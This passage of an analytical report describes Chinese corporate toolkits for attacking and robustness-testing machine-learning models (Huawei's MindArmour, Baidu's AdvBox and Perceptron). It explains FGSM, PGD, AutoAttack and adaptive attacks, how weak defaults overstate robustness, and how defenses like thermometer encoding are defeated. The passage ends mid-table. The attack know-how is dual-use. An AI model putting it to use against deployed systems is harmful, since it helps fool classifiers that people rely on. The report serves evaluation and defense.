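# Chinese corporate toolkits for adversarial attack and robustness testing

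## Adversarial examples, and what it means to test a model against them

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately and slightly altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong but a person would not. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists known cases in which a model classified stop signs as speed-limit signs and high-security systems misidentified people wearing glasses. Testing a model against adversarial examples means attacking it within stated limits and counting how often it still answers correctly. Researchers have collected the usual attacks in open-source libraries. The Chinese companies Huawei (MindArmour), Baidu (AdvBox), Alibaba (EasyRobust) and Tencent (AI-Infra-Guard) have published software that attacks machine-learning systems to test or harden them.

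Such software could also serve the Chinese military. Defense-linked institutions (the People's Liberation Army, the state arms companies, and universities or institutes with documented military research ties) need a way to decide whether a model meets stated requirements and may enter use, a formal decision called qualification. A robustness score can support that decision only if the test was hard enough, and published tests have often been too easy.

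### Budgets and attacks

Testers set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change to an input that a test allows. They measure the change in one of three ways, which Goodman, Hao and colleagues (2020) define for images in *Advbox*, the paper on Baidu's tool. l0 is the number of pixels that differ, l2 is the straight-line distance between the original and the altered image, and l∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value.

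The l∞ measure is the most common. *VanillaBench* (2026) took 118 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Of these, 98 have an l∞ budget of 8/255 and 20 have an l2 budget of 0.5. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets a value of 100 change to anything from 92 to 108. For ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the l∞ budget is 4/255. These budgets roughly approximate the changes a person would overlook. An l∞ score at 8/255 doesn't cover a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels a great deal, or a small rotation, which changes nearly all of them.

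The simplest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. To train a model is to adjust its parameters θ so as to lower a loss J(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the model's answer on input x departs from the correct label y. FGSM leaves the parameters alone and changes the input so as to raise the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss, and FGSM moves every value by the full budget in that direction:

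x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

A linear classifier with three inputs and weights (1, −2, 3) shows the arithmetic. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products to get a score, and predicts class A if the score is above zero and class B if it is below. The example (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) belongs to class A and is classified correctly, with a score of 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.3. Lowering this score raises the loss, so FGSM moves each input against the sign of its weight. With ε = 0.1, the example becomes (0.1, 0.2, 0.0) and its score becomes 0.1 − 0.4 + 0 = −0.3, so the classifier predicts class B.

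No input value changed by more than 0.1, yet the score fell by 0.6, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values (0.1 × 6). The answer therefore changes at a budget of 0.3/6 = 0.05. The classifier is robust on this input at ε = 0.04 but not at ε = 0.06, so a robustness claim means little without its budget.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general form. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, changing each input by up to ε can move the score by ε·m·n. The possible change in score therefore grows with the number of inputs, and even a small image has thousands. They tested this on a linear model (logistic regression) that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. FGSM with ε = 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%.

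For a linear model FGSM is exact, since the gradient is the same everywhere. Deep networks behave differently. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks respond along a straight line from an image to its FGSM counterpart and found more non-linearity there than in a random direction, which counts against Goodfellow's view that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. It also gives a reason to take small steps and look at the gradient again after each one. That is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

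xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π pulls the input back to the edge of the budget whenever a step has left it. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. On the three-input classifier, starting from the original input with α = 0.04, two steps move each value by 0.08. A third would bring the change to 0.12, so Π cuts it back to 0.1, and PGD ends at the same point as FGSM. On a deep network, PGD usually finds an input with a higher loss than FGSM does.

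### Hardening a model, and attacking it from outside

The main defense is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and trains it on the results. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of the average, over the data, of [ max over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attack solves the inner maximization, and training solves the outer minimization. The quality of the defense depends on how well the developer solves the inner problem. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples and cut its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large perturbation budgets, networks trained this way learn to handle FGSM's narrow set of examples but show no robustness against PGD. Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues'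 larger CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% on these images after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training with PGD.

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, which use the model's parameters and gradients. In a black-box attack, the tester sees only the model's outputs and searches for adversarial examples by trying different inputs. A tester can also compute adversarial examples on a similar model and use them against the target, because many of them transfer between models. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, and says the main reason for white-box testing is to show how a system performs against a worst-case adversary. An institution that has the model it is testing has no reason to rely on black-box attacks alone. The gap between white-box and black-box results is wide, as Mądry and colleagues found for their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255.

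| Attack | Model on which the testers computed the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained on ordinary images only | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A second adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM | The model itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The model itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The model itself | 45.8% |

Several toolkits, including Baidu's, also test for natural corruption, meaning changes that no attacker chose, such as noise, blur, weather or rotation. Corruption tests measure how a model does on typical bad inputs, whereas attacks look for the worst input within the budget. In the three-input example, only two of the eight ways to shift every value up or down by 0.1 change the answer. A tester who picked at random would see the classifier hold up three times in four, although an attacker would succeed every time. With thousands of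 pixels, the chance of finding a damaging combination at random becomes tiny. Training on noise helps little for the same reason. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on randomly altered images, FGSM still fooled them on 86.2% and 90.4% of examples, about as often as an undefended network. A model that handles fog and sensor noise may therefore have no resistance to an attacker.

### Why a weak attack flatters the model

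Adversarial accuracy, which most papers call robust accuracy, is the share of attacked inputs that a model still classifies correctly. The measured value is an upper bound on the true one, because the score counts every failed attack as a success for the model, even when an adversarial example exists within the budget and the attack missed it. One model in the table above scores 56.1% under FGSM but 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, so a developer who ran only FGSM could have reported the higher figure.

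PGD can miss many of a model's adversarial examples. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces this to the fixed step size, which the tester has to guess, and to the usual loss, cross-entropy. When a model is very confident, the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's class scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, though it changes none of the model's answers.

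Their own version of PGD, called Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε, halves it when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far. For the loss they proposed a ratio, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − z_r) / (z₁ − z₃)

In this formula, z_y is the score of the correct class, z_r is the highest score among the wrong classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by the same positive constant leaves the loss unchanged, which can greatly change the measured accuracy. One defense from 2020, whose inventors had reported 31.4% accuracy, had 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0.00% under Auto-PGD with a version of DLR.

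Croce and Hein then combined four attacks under the name AutoAttack: Auto-PGD with each of the two losses, FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random square patches with up to 5,000 queries per image. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds, and the tester has no settings to tune. Under AutoAttack, 48 of 49 published models had lower accuracy than their original papers reported, by more than ten points for 13 of them and by more than thirty for 8.

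Combining attacks matters because models fail in different ways. One of the 49 models used an activation function that keeps only the largest values in each layer, so tiny changes to the input make the output jump and gradients become useless. FAB left its accuracy at 79.28%, while Square Attack, which needs no gradients, lowered it to 20.44%. All four attacks together lowered it to 18.50%, compared with a reported accuracy under attack of 52.4%.

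RobustBench still uses AutoAttack as its standard test. *Auto-ART* (2026) took ten CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard, with robust accuracy ranging from 43.21% to 70.69% at 8/255, so even the best of them fails on nearly three in ten images under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) took two shortcuts, leaving out FAB and using a quarter of the test images, and got scores about half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's.

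Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack. A more demanding test is the adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one that the attacker builds after the defense is fully specified and with full knowledge of it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all thirteen defenses they took from leading conferences, although nearly all of the inventors had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. They mostly read each defense closely to find the one or two components on which it depended, then wrote a loss that targeted those components and kept the attack simple. If a defense contains a step without a usable gradient, the attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. No single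 strategy worked on all thirteen, and the paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which means that no toolkit can fully replace a skilled attacker.

### What a toolkit supplies, and four degrees of use

Most toolkits contain ready-made attacks, defenses such as adversarial training, metrics such as adversarial accuracy, and connections to machine learning frameworks. White-box attacks need gradients from the model's own framework, so these connections determine who can use a toolkit. The documentation of IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox lists TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch and MXNet among its supported libraries, but neither Baidu's PaddlePaddle nor Huawei's MindSpore. Teams that use either of those frameworks therefore have a practical reason to consider a Chinese toolkit, regardless of the quality of its attacks.

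Two toolkits that list the same attack may give different results. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) ranked 102 attacks on nine networks by how close each came to the best result any of them achieved. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Small choices, such as the loss function or the number of restarts, often explain such gaps. Cinà and colleagues warn that a model certified with a poor attack may still be easy to fool, so a qualifying body would need to know which library a tester used, and preferably check it.

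An institution can use a toolkit at four levels. The weakest is citation, where a paper lists the toolkit among related work. The second is experiment, where researchers run its attacks on their own models, usually to show that a new method works. Goodman and colleagues, for instance, thank three groups for citing AdvBox and one for using it. The third is laboratory testing, where staff assigned to evaluate models run the toolkit on a system proposed for deployment and report the result to whoever decides whether to deploy it. The strongest is an acceptance requirement, which is a contract clause, standard or test specification requiring a model to reach a set accuracy under a named tool's attacks before the buyer takes delivery, for example 50% at ε = 8/255.

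Only laboratory testing and acceptance requirements bear on qualification. A paper from a military university that runs PGD from MindArmour is good evidence that its researchers know how to use the tool. But the experiment doesn't determine whether any model enters service, and the researchers may have picked the library because it was free and fitted their framework. Laboratory testing leaves other traces, such as test reports and equipment lists, and acceptance requirements appear in tenders and standards. A military would keep many of these documents secret, so their absence from the public record is weaker evidence than it would be for a civilian buyer.

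## What Huawei's MindArmour tests, according to its code and documentation

MindArmour, which Huawei also calls MindSpore Armour, is a Python package that adds security and privacy tests to MindSpore, Huawei's machine learning framework. MindSpore's documentation lists 2.0 as the current version. The package has modules for adversarial attacks and defenses, fuzz testing, privacy and data drift. The attack and fuzz testing modules are the most relevant to qualification because they measure how altered inputs affect a model.

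### Twenty-one attacks

The reference page for the attack module, MindSpore's *mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks*, describes 15 white-box attacks and 6 black-box attacks.

| Group | Attacks | How they work |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, one step | FGSM, the fast gradient method, the least-likely class method, and a randomized version of each | Take a single step along the gradient or its sign. The least-likely class method pushes the input toward the class the model thinks least probable. |
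| White-box, many steps | Basic iterative method, PGD, momentum iterative method, diverse input method, and a combination of momentum and diverse input | Repeat smaller steps. Momentum carries part of each step's direction into the next, and the diverse input method transforms the image at random before each step. |
| White-box, smallest change | DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner l2, L-BFGS, JSMA | Look for a small change that alters the answer. JSMA concentrates the change in the few pixels that matter most. |
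| Black-box | NES, HopSkipJump, genetic attack, particle swarm attack, pointwise attack, salt-and-pepper noise | Try many inputs and use the model's outputs to choose the next ones. |

DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters a classifier's answer, unlike an attack with a fixed budget. It treats the boundary between two classes as locally flat, moves the input straight to the nearest boundary, and goes slightly past it. The three-input classifier from the previous section has weights (1, −2, 3) and a score of 0.3. The shortest move to a score of zero subtracts 0.3/14 times the weights, where 14 is the sum of the squared weights. This takes the input from (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) to about (0.179, 0.143, 0.036), an l2 distance of 0.08. MindArmour's default overshoot of 2% then brings the score to −0.006, which changes the answer to class B. On a deep network the boundary is curved, so DeepFool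 repeats the move up to 50 times. The tester learns how far each input is from failure, not only whether it passes at one budget.

MindArmour's default settings are a poor guide for a serious test. The default budget is 0.07 of the data range for FGSM and 0.3 for PGD, or about 18 and 77 levels on the 0–255 scale. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8. A tester who lowers PGD's budget to 8/255 also has to lower the default step size of 0.1. Each pixel can then move only within an interval 0.063 wide, so every step overshoots, the projection puts the pixel back on the edge, and the attack never tries the values in between. PGD also takes only five steps by default, while Mądry and colleagues used 7 and 20.

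The Carlini–Wagner attack has a similar problem. It is meant to find a small l2 change, but by default it returns the first adversarial example it finds. Unless the tester turns off the "fast" option, the measured distance will be larger than necessary, and the model will look more robust than it is.

The list includes none of the four attacks in AutoAttack, and the newest papers the module cites date from 2019. Testers can close part of this gap because 12 of the 15 white-box attacks accept a custom loss function. Testers can run PGD with Croce and Hein's DLR loss or write a loss for an adaptive attack, but in either case they need to know why the default loss is inadequate.

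The black-box attacks differ in how much of the model's output they need. NES estimates the gradient by querying the model with slightly different versions of an image and comparing the outputs, with a default limit of 10,000 queries. It can use all the class probabilities, only the top few, or a ranked list of labels. HopSkipJump needs only the final label. It starts from an image that the model misclassifies and moves it closer to the original while keeping it misclassified.

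DeepFool, the genetic attack and the particle swarm attack also accept object detectors, models that find and label several objects in one image. The tester sets the share of objects that the detector may still find after the attack, which is 30% by default.

### Training on attacks and screening inputs

MindArmour's main defense is adversarial training. The basic class, in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.defenses.adversarial_defense*, trains a network on adversarial examples that the developer supplies. Other classes generate the examples during training. MindSpore's *mindarmour.adv_robustness.defenses* describes one that takes a list of attacks and another, natural adversarial defense (NAD), that uses FGSM with a default budget of 0.1. A third uses PGD, with a default budget of 0.3 and five steps of 0.1, according to MindSpore's source code. By default, each class replaces half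 the training images with adversarial versions. PGD takes more computation because it computes a gradient at each of its five steps.

The developer can also screen inputs without changing the network. MindSpore's *mindarmour.adv_robustness.detectors* includes six detectors. Two use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. One rejects images that the autoencoder rebuilds badly, and the other compares the model's predictions for the original and rebuilt images. A third blurs the image and flags it if the prediction changes a great deal. A region-based detector samples points around the input, ten by default, because adversarial examples tend to lie close to a class boundary and their neighbors often get a different label.

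The similarity detector compares each query with earlier ones and rejects those that are too similar, since black-box attacks send many near-copies of one image. It does not protect against an attacker who computes an adversarial example on another model and sends it once. The sixth detector combines several others, by majority vote or by requiring all or any of them to raise an alarm.

Every threshold balances missed attacks against false alarms. The default false alarm rate is 5% for the blurring detector, 1% for the detector that measures reconstruction error and 0.1% for the similarity detector. At 5%, a system that checks 30 video frames a second would raise an average of 1.5 false alarms a second on ordinary footage. An attacker who knows about the detector can also search for inputs that fool both it and the model. MindArmour has no ready-made attack on both, so a tester would have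 to write a combined loss function.

### The scores

The evaluation module calculates metrics for attacks and for defenses. MindSpore's *mindarmour.adv_robustness.evaluations* includes a small example with three inputs and four classes. The correct classes are 4, 2 and 1. After the attack, the model gives these probabilities:

- (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6), so it still answers class 4
- (0.1, 0.0, 0.8, 0.1), so it answers class 3
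- (0.0, 0.9, 0.1, 0.0), so it answers class 2

The attack therefore succeeds on the second and third inputs. The metrics for the example work out as follows.

| Metric | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification rate (MR) | Share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong | 2/3 |
| Average confidence of adversarial class (ACAC) | Probability the model gives its wrong answer | (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85 |
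| Average confidence of true class (ACTC) | Probability the model still gives the correct class | 0 |
| Noise tolerance estimation (NTE) | Gap between the wrong answer and the next most probable class | (0.7 + 0.8)/2 = 0.75 |

Two further metrics compare each original image with its altered version. One averages the l0, l2 or l∞ distance between the two, and the other averages their structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look.

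For an untargeted attack, one that accepts any wrong answer, adversarial accuracy is 1 minus MR, or 1/3 here. The other metrics cover only successful attacks, so they can mislead when an attack rarely works. An attack that fools the model on only the ten easiest images in a thousand may show a tiny average distance, though the model resisted the attack on the other 990.

The defense metrics compare a model's answers before and after hardening. Classification accuracy variance (CAV) is the change in accuracy, not a statistical variance. The rectify ratio (CRR) is the share of inputs that the hardened model newly gets right, and the sacrifice ratio (CSR) is the share it newly gets wrong, so CAV equals CRR minus CSR. Two other metrics use only inputs that both models classify correctly. Confidence variance (CCV) is the average change in the model's confidence, and output stability (COS) compares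 the full sets of class probabilities.

In MindSpore's example, the original model gets all three inputs right and the defended model gets two right, so CAV is −1/3, CRR is 0 and CSR is 1/3. Confidence changes by 0.1 on each of the two inputs that both models get right, so CCV is 0.1.

Four more metrics for defenses against black-box attacks measure the change in the number of queries an attacker needs, the change in the attack's success rate, the rate of false alarms, and the extra time that ordinary queries take. In the example, two attacks that needed 20 and 10 queries against the original model need 50 and 60 against the defended one.

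None of these metrics has a pass mark. A body that used them for qualification would have to choose the attack, the budget and the minimum score itself.

### Huawei's tutorial on handwritten digits

Huawei's tutorial combines the attack, defense and evaluation modules on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. The user first trains a small image classifier and measures its accuracy on unaltered test images. The user then runs FGSM against it and calculates the attack metrics on the results. Finally, the user hardens the classifier with NAD and measures its accuracy again on both the ordinary and adversarial images.

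The tutorial teaches the workflow well, but its test is easy because it checks the classifier with FGSM examples, the same kind NAD trains it on. Such training can leave a network vulnerable to PGD, so a user who wants to know whether the hardening worked should also run PGD, which is in the same module. The user should also generate the attack examples on the hardened network, because examples computed on the original network target its old weights.

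Testing on digits also makes the result look better. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a network can undo a change of 0.3 by rounding each pixel to 0 or 1. Rounding doesn't work on photographs, where intermediate values carry much of the information. Success on this tutorial is weak evidence of how well NAD would work on a model that recognizes vehicles in aerial images.

### Fuzz testing

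Fuzz testing is a method from ordinary software engineering in which a program feeds large numbers of altered inputs to another program and watches for errors. Good fuzzers favor inputs that make the program run code it hasn't run before. Neural networks run the same code for nearly every input, so researchers substituted neuron coverage, which measures how much of the network's internal behavior a set of inputs has brought out. MindArmour's fuzzer follows DeepHunter, a published framework of this kind. MindSpore's *mindarmour.fuzz_testing* gives its settings, and a run goes like this:

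1. The tester supplies seed inputs, which are images with their correct labels, and chooses a coverage measure.
2. The fuzzer picks a seed and produces altered versions of it, 20 by default. The available changes include 15 natural ones, such as rotation, blur, contrast and noise, and three attacks: FGSM, PGD and the combination of momentum and diverse input.
3. It runs the model on the altered images and measures coverage.
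4. Images that raise coverage become new seeds, so later changes build on them.
5. The process repeats, up to 10,000 times by default, which allows as many as 200,000 altered images.

At the end the tester receives the altered images, their labels, the model's predictions, the changes that produced each image, and a summary of the metrics. A failure is an image whose prediction differs from its label. Each altered image keeps the label of its seed, even though the alteration can change what the image shows. The example in the documentation allows rotations of 90 degrees, which turn an N into a Z, and FGSM with a budget of 0.4, which is enough to make a black pixel and a white one almost the same gray. Someone therefore has to look at the failures before counting them as faults in the model.

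A network with four neurons shows how the fuzzer computes coverage. During training, each neuron's output ranged from 0 to 1. Two test images produce these outputs:

| Neuron | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.02 |

MindArmour offers five measures, most of them from a paper called DeepGauge.

| Measure | Definition | Result here |
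|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold (default 0.1) on at least one image | A and C: 2/4 = 50% |
| Top-k neuron coverage | Share of neurons that are among the k largest in their layer on at least one image (default k = 3) | With k = 1 and all four in one layer, only C: 25% |
| k-multisection coverage | Share of sections covered after dividing each neuron's training range into k equal parts (default 100) | With k = 4, 5 of 16 sections: 31% |
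| Neuron boundary coverage | Number of times a neuron goes above or below its training range, divided by twice the number of neurons | C goes above: 1/8 = 12.5% |
| Super-neuron activation coverage | Share of neurons that go above their training range | C: 1/4 = 25% |

Suppose the fuzzer now blurs image 1, and the outputs become 0.60, 0.20, 0.70 and 0.00. Neuron B passes the threshold for the first time, so neuron coverage rises to 75%. The blurred image becomes a new seed, whether or not the model classified it correctly.

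This example also shows why high coverage doesn't guarantee a thorough test. Each measure treats neurons separately, but a network's output depends on their combination. With two neurons and four sections each, four images can cover all eight sections while testing only four of the sixteen possible combinations. A fault could occur in any of the other twelve.

Research on real networks has given more reason to doubt structural coverage measures. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, found adversarial examples throughout the sections that these measures define, where ordinary images were sparse. They argued that fuzzers probably found faults because they searched for adversarial examples, and that coverage contributed little. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang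 and colleagues (2020) tested the value of coverage directly by changing existing attacks so that they also raised neuron coverage. The resulting tests found fewer faults, looked less natural, and pushed the model's wrong answers toward a few classes.

MindArmour's fuzzer is still useful despite these results, which concern the use of coverage to guide testing. It applies a wide range of blurs, rotations and noise, and a wrong answer on a slightly blurred image is a real fault however the fuzzer found it. But a coverage figure in a test report shouldn't count as evidence of robustness. A tester could check whether coverage helps on a particular model by applying the same changes to randomly chosen seeds and comparing the number of failures.

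### Privacy, drift and protection of the model file

The privacy module covers what a model reveals about its training data. In a membership inference attack, the tester tries to determine from a model's outputs whether a particular record was in the training set. In a model inversion attack, the tester tries to reconstruct training inputs from the model. MindSpore's overview describes both as ways to assess privacy risk.

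The corresponding defense is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the trained model. MindArmour's README describes versions of the common training algorithms SGD, Momentum and Adam that add Gaussian noise during training. The README also describes two methods for tracking the privacy budget, the total amount of information that training may reveal. More noise strengthens privacy but usually lowers accuracy.

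Data drift detection monitors a model's inputs during use and warns when they no longer resemble earlier data. A model that identifies ships in summer images might get worse in winter even without an attack. Drift detection would be useful after a model enters service because qualification tests cover only the data that testers had at the time.

Two further functions protect the model file, one by encrypting it and the other by obfuscating the network's structure. According to MindSpore's *Dynamic Model Obfuscation*, the owner chooses a secret number and the share of the network's operations to disguise (80% in the example). The model gives exactly its original outputs when loaded with the secret number and wrong results with any other number. *DynaMO* (2024), a paper by outside researchers on protecting models in mobile apps, classes this method as "half-dynamic", in contrast to static methods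 that leave the order of the computation intact.

Instead of a number, the owner can supply a function that looks complicated but always returns the same answer. MindSpore's documentation suggests testing whether 7y² − 1 equals x², which is never true for whole numbers. But the printed code writes the squares with ^, which in Python is a bitwise operator, not a power. The function therefore returns "true" for x = 3 and y = 0, so an owner who copied it would not get the constant answer that the method requires.

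Obfuscation makes a white-box attack harder for someone who steals the model file. It doesn't make the model more robust, because an obfuscated model gives the same answers as the original. An attacker who can query the model can still use a black-box attack.

### What MindArmour leaves out

MindArmour is built around MindSpore. Version 2.0 needs MindSpore 1.7 or later, and the white-box attacks accept only MindSpore networks. To run them on a PyTorch model, a team would have to convert it first and confirm that the converted copy behaves the same way. The black-box attacks need only a function that takes an array of inputs and returns predictions, so a tester could write one that calls a model in another framework or on a remote server. Testing this way doesn't provide the gradients that the strongest tests need.

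Nearly all the documented examples concern image classification. Many of the attack examples run on a single row of three or five numbers, and others on random 32 × 32 arrays, so they show how to call the functions but give no results for a real model. Three attacks target object detection. None of the listed attacks is designed for text, speech, radar signals or three-dimensional point clouds, or for models that track objects over time or control a vehicle. Testers could pass infrared or satellite images to the attacks as arrays, but would have to work out suitable budgets themselves. The modules also have no tests for instructions hidden in a language model's input or for data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data.

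MindArmour's most important gap for military use is its lack of physical attacks. A sticker or painted pattern on a vehicle has to work from different distances and angles, in changing light, and through a noisy camera. To test for this, an attack must optimize one pattern over many such conditions and confine it to a patch of the image. None of MindArmour's 21 attacks does this. The diverse input method comes closest because it randomly transforms the image at each step, but it is designed to help adversarial examples transfer to other models, and it may alter every pixel.

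The fuzzer's changes to perspective, brightness and blur simulate only natural corruptions. A model could pass both the fuzzer and a PGD attack at 8/255 and still fail to recognize a truck with a printed pattern on its roof.

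## What Baidu's AdvBox tests, according to its code and paper

AdvBox is Baidu's general toolkit for attacking neural networks. Its accompanying demonstrations include a printed T-shirt that hides its wearer from an object detector, a kind of physical attack that MindArmour lacks. AdvBox has fewer attacks than MindArmour but works with more frameworks. Goodman and colleagues list PaddlePaddle, PyTorch, Caffe2, MXNet, Keras and TensorFlow, so most teams could attack a model without converting it first. On the project's front page in 2018, they wrote that Baidu itself used the toolkit widely.

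### How an attack runs

The software has three main classes. The model class wraps a network and returns its predictions and gradients. The adversary class holds the original input, the target and any adversarial example found so far. The attack class contains the methods that search for adversarial examples.

To test the three-input classifier from the first section, the tester wraps it in a model object and puts the input (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and its label, class A, in an adversary object. An FGSM attack object then gets the gradient from the model object and changes each input value by a small amount, say 0.04. The resulting input, (0.16, 0.14, 0.06), scores 0.06, so the classifier still assigns class A and the adversary object rejects the input. With a change of 0.06, the score falls to −0.06, the class becomes B, and the adversary object accepts the input as an adversarial example. Some of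 AdvBox's attacks adjust their own settings in this way to find the smallest change they can.

Only the model class depends on the framework, so the same attack code works on PyTorch and PaddlePaddle models. But the tester has to describe the model correctly. The documentation for *Adversarialbox*, AdvBox's main component, includes an attack on ResNet50, a common image classifier, in Keras. The tester supplies the range of pixel values (0 to 255), the averages to subtract from the three color channels (104, 116 and 123), and the layer that holds the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. If an average or the layer is wrong, the attack follows a misleading or very small gradient, so it fails more often and the model looks more robust than it is.

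AdvBox can also attack a model through GraphPipe, a program that serves models over a network. AdvBox sends it images and reads the scores it returns. This extends the toolkit to model files from Caffe2, CNTK, MATLAB and Chainer, but only for black-box attacks, because GraphPipe returns no gradients.

Baidu's command-line tool, built on GraphPipe, requires no programming. It runs the local search attack, which changes a few pixels, checks how the scores change, and continues the search around the pixels that mattered most. By default it changes five pixels per round for up to 200 rounds. In Baidu's example, the tool attacks the small classifier SqueezeNet with a picture of a mug and changes the label within a few rounds, which takes about 100 seconds. In the log, the new label has a probability of 0.13%. Equal probabilities across a thousand classes would be 0.1% each, so a tester shouldn't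 read this number as the model's confidence.

### Attacks and defenses

Goodman and colleagues list six attacks in their 2020 paper, while the code documentation lists ten. The two lists overlap on five.

| Attack | 2020 paper | Code documentation |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Yes | Yes |
| Basic iterative method (BIM) | Yes | Yes |
| DeepFool | Yes | Yes |
| JSMA | Yes | Yes |
| Carlini–Wagner | Yes | Yes |
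| PGD | Yes | No |
| L-BFGS, least-likely class method, momentum iterative method | No | Yes |
| Single pixel attack, local search (both black-box) | No | Yes |

PGD is the most important difference, because it is the usual standard for white-box tests. BIM is similar. Baidu based this part of AdvBox on the first version of Foolbox, a European library whose *Gradient-based attacks* documentation treats BIM as PGD without a random start. Random starts let a tester attack the same image several times from different points, and some attempts may succeed where others fail. A tester who relied on the documented list would have to add random starts.

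Neither list includes AutoAttack or any of its four components. The tutorials also mostly use weak attacks. Of the eight notebooks in the documentation, four use FGSM, two use DeepFool and two use JSMA. In a catalogue of machine learning tools, Edwin Wenink calls the documentation incomplete and notes that finding all the advertised attacks in the code takes some effort. An institution would therefore have to check which attacks AdvBox contains and whether they work before using it for qualification.

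Four of the paper's six defenses change how the developer trains the model or what form its input takes, and the other two clean up images before they reach the model.

| Defense | How it works |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains the model on adversarial examples |
| Gaussian augmentation | Trains the model on copies with random noise |
| Label smoothing | Trains the model toward, say, 90% confidence in the correct class instead of 100% |
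| Thermometer encoding | Replaces each pixel value with a row of digits showing which thresholds it exceeds |
| Feature squeezing | Rounds pixel values to fewer levels |
| Spatial smoothing | Replaces each pixel with a typical value from its neighborhood |

Feature squeezing shows why cleaning up the input is an unreliable defense. Suppose the developer rounds each pixel to one of eight values, about 36 apart, instead of keeping all 256. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8, a pixel with a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. All of those values round to 109, as 100 does, so the attack has no effect on that pixel. A pixel with a value of 90 rounds to 73, but if the attacker raises it to 98, it rounds to 109, so the defense turns a change of 8 into a change of 36. An attacker who knows the rounding rule can concentrate on pixels close to a rounding threshold.

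Thermometer encoding has a worse record. With thresholds at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, it turns a pixel value of 0.35 into 1110000000. The digits jump from 0 to 1, so the encoding has no useful gradient, and ordinary white-box attacks work poorly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defeated this defense in 2018 by computing gradients through a smooth approximation of the encoding. Goodman and colleagues still included it two years later and gave no results for any of the six defenses they listed. They describe adversarial training as a common baseline, and it is the safest of the six for a developer who expects a capable attacker.

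### Perceptron and the smallest change that causes failure

Baidu's team wrote a separate benchmark, Perceptron, to measure the robustness of image classifiers and object detectors. Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *Summary* lists two versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack and ten other tests, which cover several kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, brightness, contrast, rotation and small shifts of the image. Goodman and colleagues also include bad weather, but the *Summary* lists no weather test.

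Each test searches for the smallest change that makes the model fail, according to Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *perceptron.benchmarks*. The Gaussian noise test starts with almost no noise and raises the level in up to 10,000 steps until the model gives a wrong answer. Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *Safety Metrics* describes similar searches for the other corruptions, with 1,000 steps by default for brightness, contrast and rotation. Like DeepFool, the tests report a distance for each image rather than only a pass or failure at a fixed perturbation budget.

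In a hypothetical test, two models each classify five images correctly, and the tester finds the smallest change, in pixel levels out of 255, that fools each model on each image.

| | Smallest change that fools the model | Accuracy at a budget of 4 | Accuracy at a budget of 8 | Average |
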